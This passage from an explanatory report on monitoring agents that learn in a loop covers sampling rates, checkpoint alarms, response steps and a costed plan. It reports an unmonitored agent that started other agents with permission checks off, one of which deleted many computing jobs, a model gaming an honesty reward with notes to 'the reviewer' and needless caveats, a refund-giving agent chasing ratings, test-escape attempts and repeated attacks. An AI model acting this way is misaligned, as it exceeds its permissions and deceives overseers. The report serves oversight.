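A second stage removed false positives and passed about 50 cases a week to researchers. Concentrating on consequential tool calls is sensible, but the low sampling rates give little protection against rare unsafe acts. At a 0.2% sampling rate and an assumed sensitivity of 90%, the chance of detecting at least one of ten unsafe acts is 1.8%.

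Some agents were not monitored at all. According to ai.rud.is, one employee's unmonitored agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that the company had since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models. For evaluations, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

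### After an alarm

An alarm is only useful if the operator has decided beforehand what happens next. For an alarm from a checkpoint, a reasonable sequence is:

1. *Repeat the test on the saved state.* In the example, the operator could confirm the alarm if at least 62 of the 250 new runs end unsafely. Thirty checkpoints with a limit of 65 have about a 32% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and the repeat reduces this to between 1% and 2%. The chance that a checkpoint detects and confirms a rise to 30% falls only from 93% to 90%.
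2. *Pause the loop.* If the repeat confirms the alarm, the loop stops. If the agent can do serious harm, it should also stop while the repeat is running. OpenAI has a comparable rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
3. *Locate the onset* by halving the gap, and look at what the agent stored or changed in that round.
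4. *Look for harm already done.* If the change came with round 147 and the loop stopped after round 160, the stronger judge can read all 280 interactions from those rounds for $14.
5. *Restore an earlier state and remove the cause.* The state after round 146 is the last normal one. The operator should also remove or correct whatever produced the bad update.
6. *Test again*, both before the loop resumes and soon afterwards.

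An example from training shows why step 5 needs both parts. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed from a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks so that it wouldn't learn them again. Similarly, when a customer-service agent gives refunds to earn good ratings, restoring its old memory only delays the problem if ratings still shape what it learns.

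Restoring the state after round 146 also discards 14 rounds of mostly useful lessons. Deleting only the bad lesson may not be enough, because the agent may have written later lessons while following it. Chen and colleagues found little evidence in the research on whether those later lessons can be repaired, or on how agents behave once they start learning again. Restoring the whole state is safer, and the operator can return later lessons to the memory after reviewing them.

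Blocking or refusing the original request once is weak evidence that the repair worked. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded in at most 1% of contests when only the first attempt counted, but in 7.9% to 16.8% when the attacker had up to 15 attempts and could learn from earlier answers. On three scenarios, an attacker that remembered its previous attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one without that memory failed in all 36. The operator should therefore let a model search for variants of the original request and add the useful ones to a separate test set. Adding them to the fixed set would mean its unsafe rate could no longer be compared with the rates from earlier checkpoints.

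When live judging raises an alarm, a person first reads the transcript. If the act was serious, the loop stops without waiting for the next checkpoint, which could easily look normal. The log of retrieved lessons then shows which ones may have caused the act. The operator can test a suspect lesson by running the same request ten times with it and ten times without it, for $1 in total. If the unsafe act occurs only with the lesson present, the operator can probably stop searching for the onset.

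### A complete plan for the 400-round loop

The plan below assumes that the agent handles customers' data and can send email, so it needs checkpoints as well as a judge in every round. It keeps the average interval between checkpoints at 20 rounds, longer than the 14 that the square-root rule gave for one set of guesses, because other checks run between checkpoints. All prices are invented, as before, including the $2 it costs to have a person read one transcript.

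| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Five runs of the 250-case test set on the starting state | $62.50 |
| 20 checkpoints, each at a random round within its block of 20 | $250.00 |
| Up to 10 extra checkpoints after borderline results or large changes | $125.00 |
| At four checkpoints, the test set on the saved starting state ($12.50) and a second judging of the first 250 transcripts ($2.50) | $60.00 |
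| Ten serious cases after every round, with 300 runs beforehand | $215.00 |
| Ordinary judge on all 8,000 live interactions | $80.00 |
| Stronger judge on about 420 flagged interactions | $21.00 |
| Stronger judge on one random interaction per round | $20.00 |
| People reading 200 transcripts to measure the judge's errors and about 60 flagged ones | $520.00 |
| Response to one confirmed alarm | $151.50 |
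| *Total* | *$1,505.00* |

The response consists of one repeat ($12.50), five runs to find the onset ($62.50), two to confirm it ($25), the review of 280 interactions ($14), one test of the repaired state ($12.50) and two early checkpoints after the loop resumes ($25). The plan doesn't include the cost of storage or the engineers' time.

The total is less than a third of the cost of running the full test set after every round. More than a third of the total pays people to read transcripts, which is worth keeping because every other number in the plan depends on the judges. If money is short, the extra checkpoints are easier to cut. If the agent can't send email or change anything outside its own workspace, the ten cases in every round could also be dropped, saving $215.

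The regular checkpoints alone take about 13 rounds on average to detect a sudden, lasting rise to 30%. The ten serious cases and the live judge could shorten that delay, but only if the change affects those cases or leads to an unsafe act in ordinary work.

Not every loop needs both checkpoints and checks in every round. The choice depends mainly on how often the state changes, how quickly the agent can do irreversible harm, and how often users make hazardous requests.

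| Design | When it suits | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before and after only | The state changes once, or the loop is a short trial with no real users and the operator keeps every saved state | When a change began, and whether another came and went |
| Fixed test set every $N$ rounds | The loop is long, most harm builds up slowly or can be undone, and hazardous requests are too rare for live judging to measure drift | Spells shorter than $N$ rounds, and harm done before the next checkpoint |
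| Fixed test set every round | Each round is a large update, such as a cycle of training, or a study needs the exact course of the change | Harm within a round, and risks that the test cases don't cover |
| Live judging of every interaction | A single interaction can do serious harm, or each round has few enough interactions to judge cheaply | Changes that no user has triggered yet |
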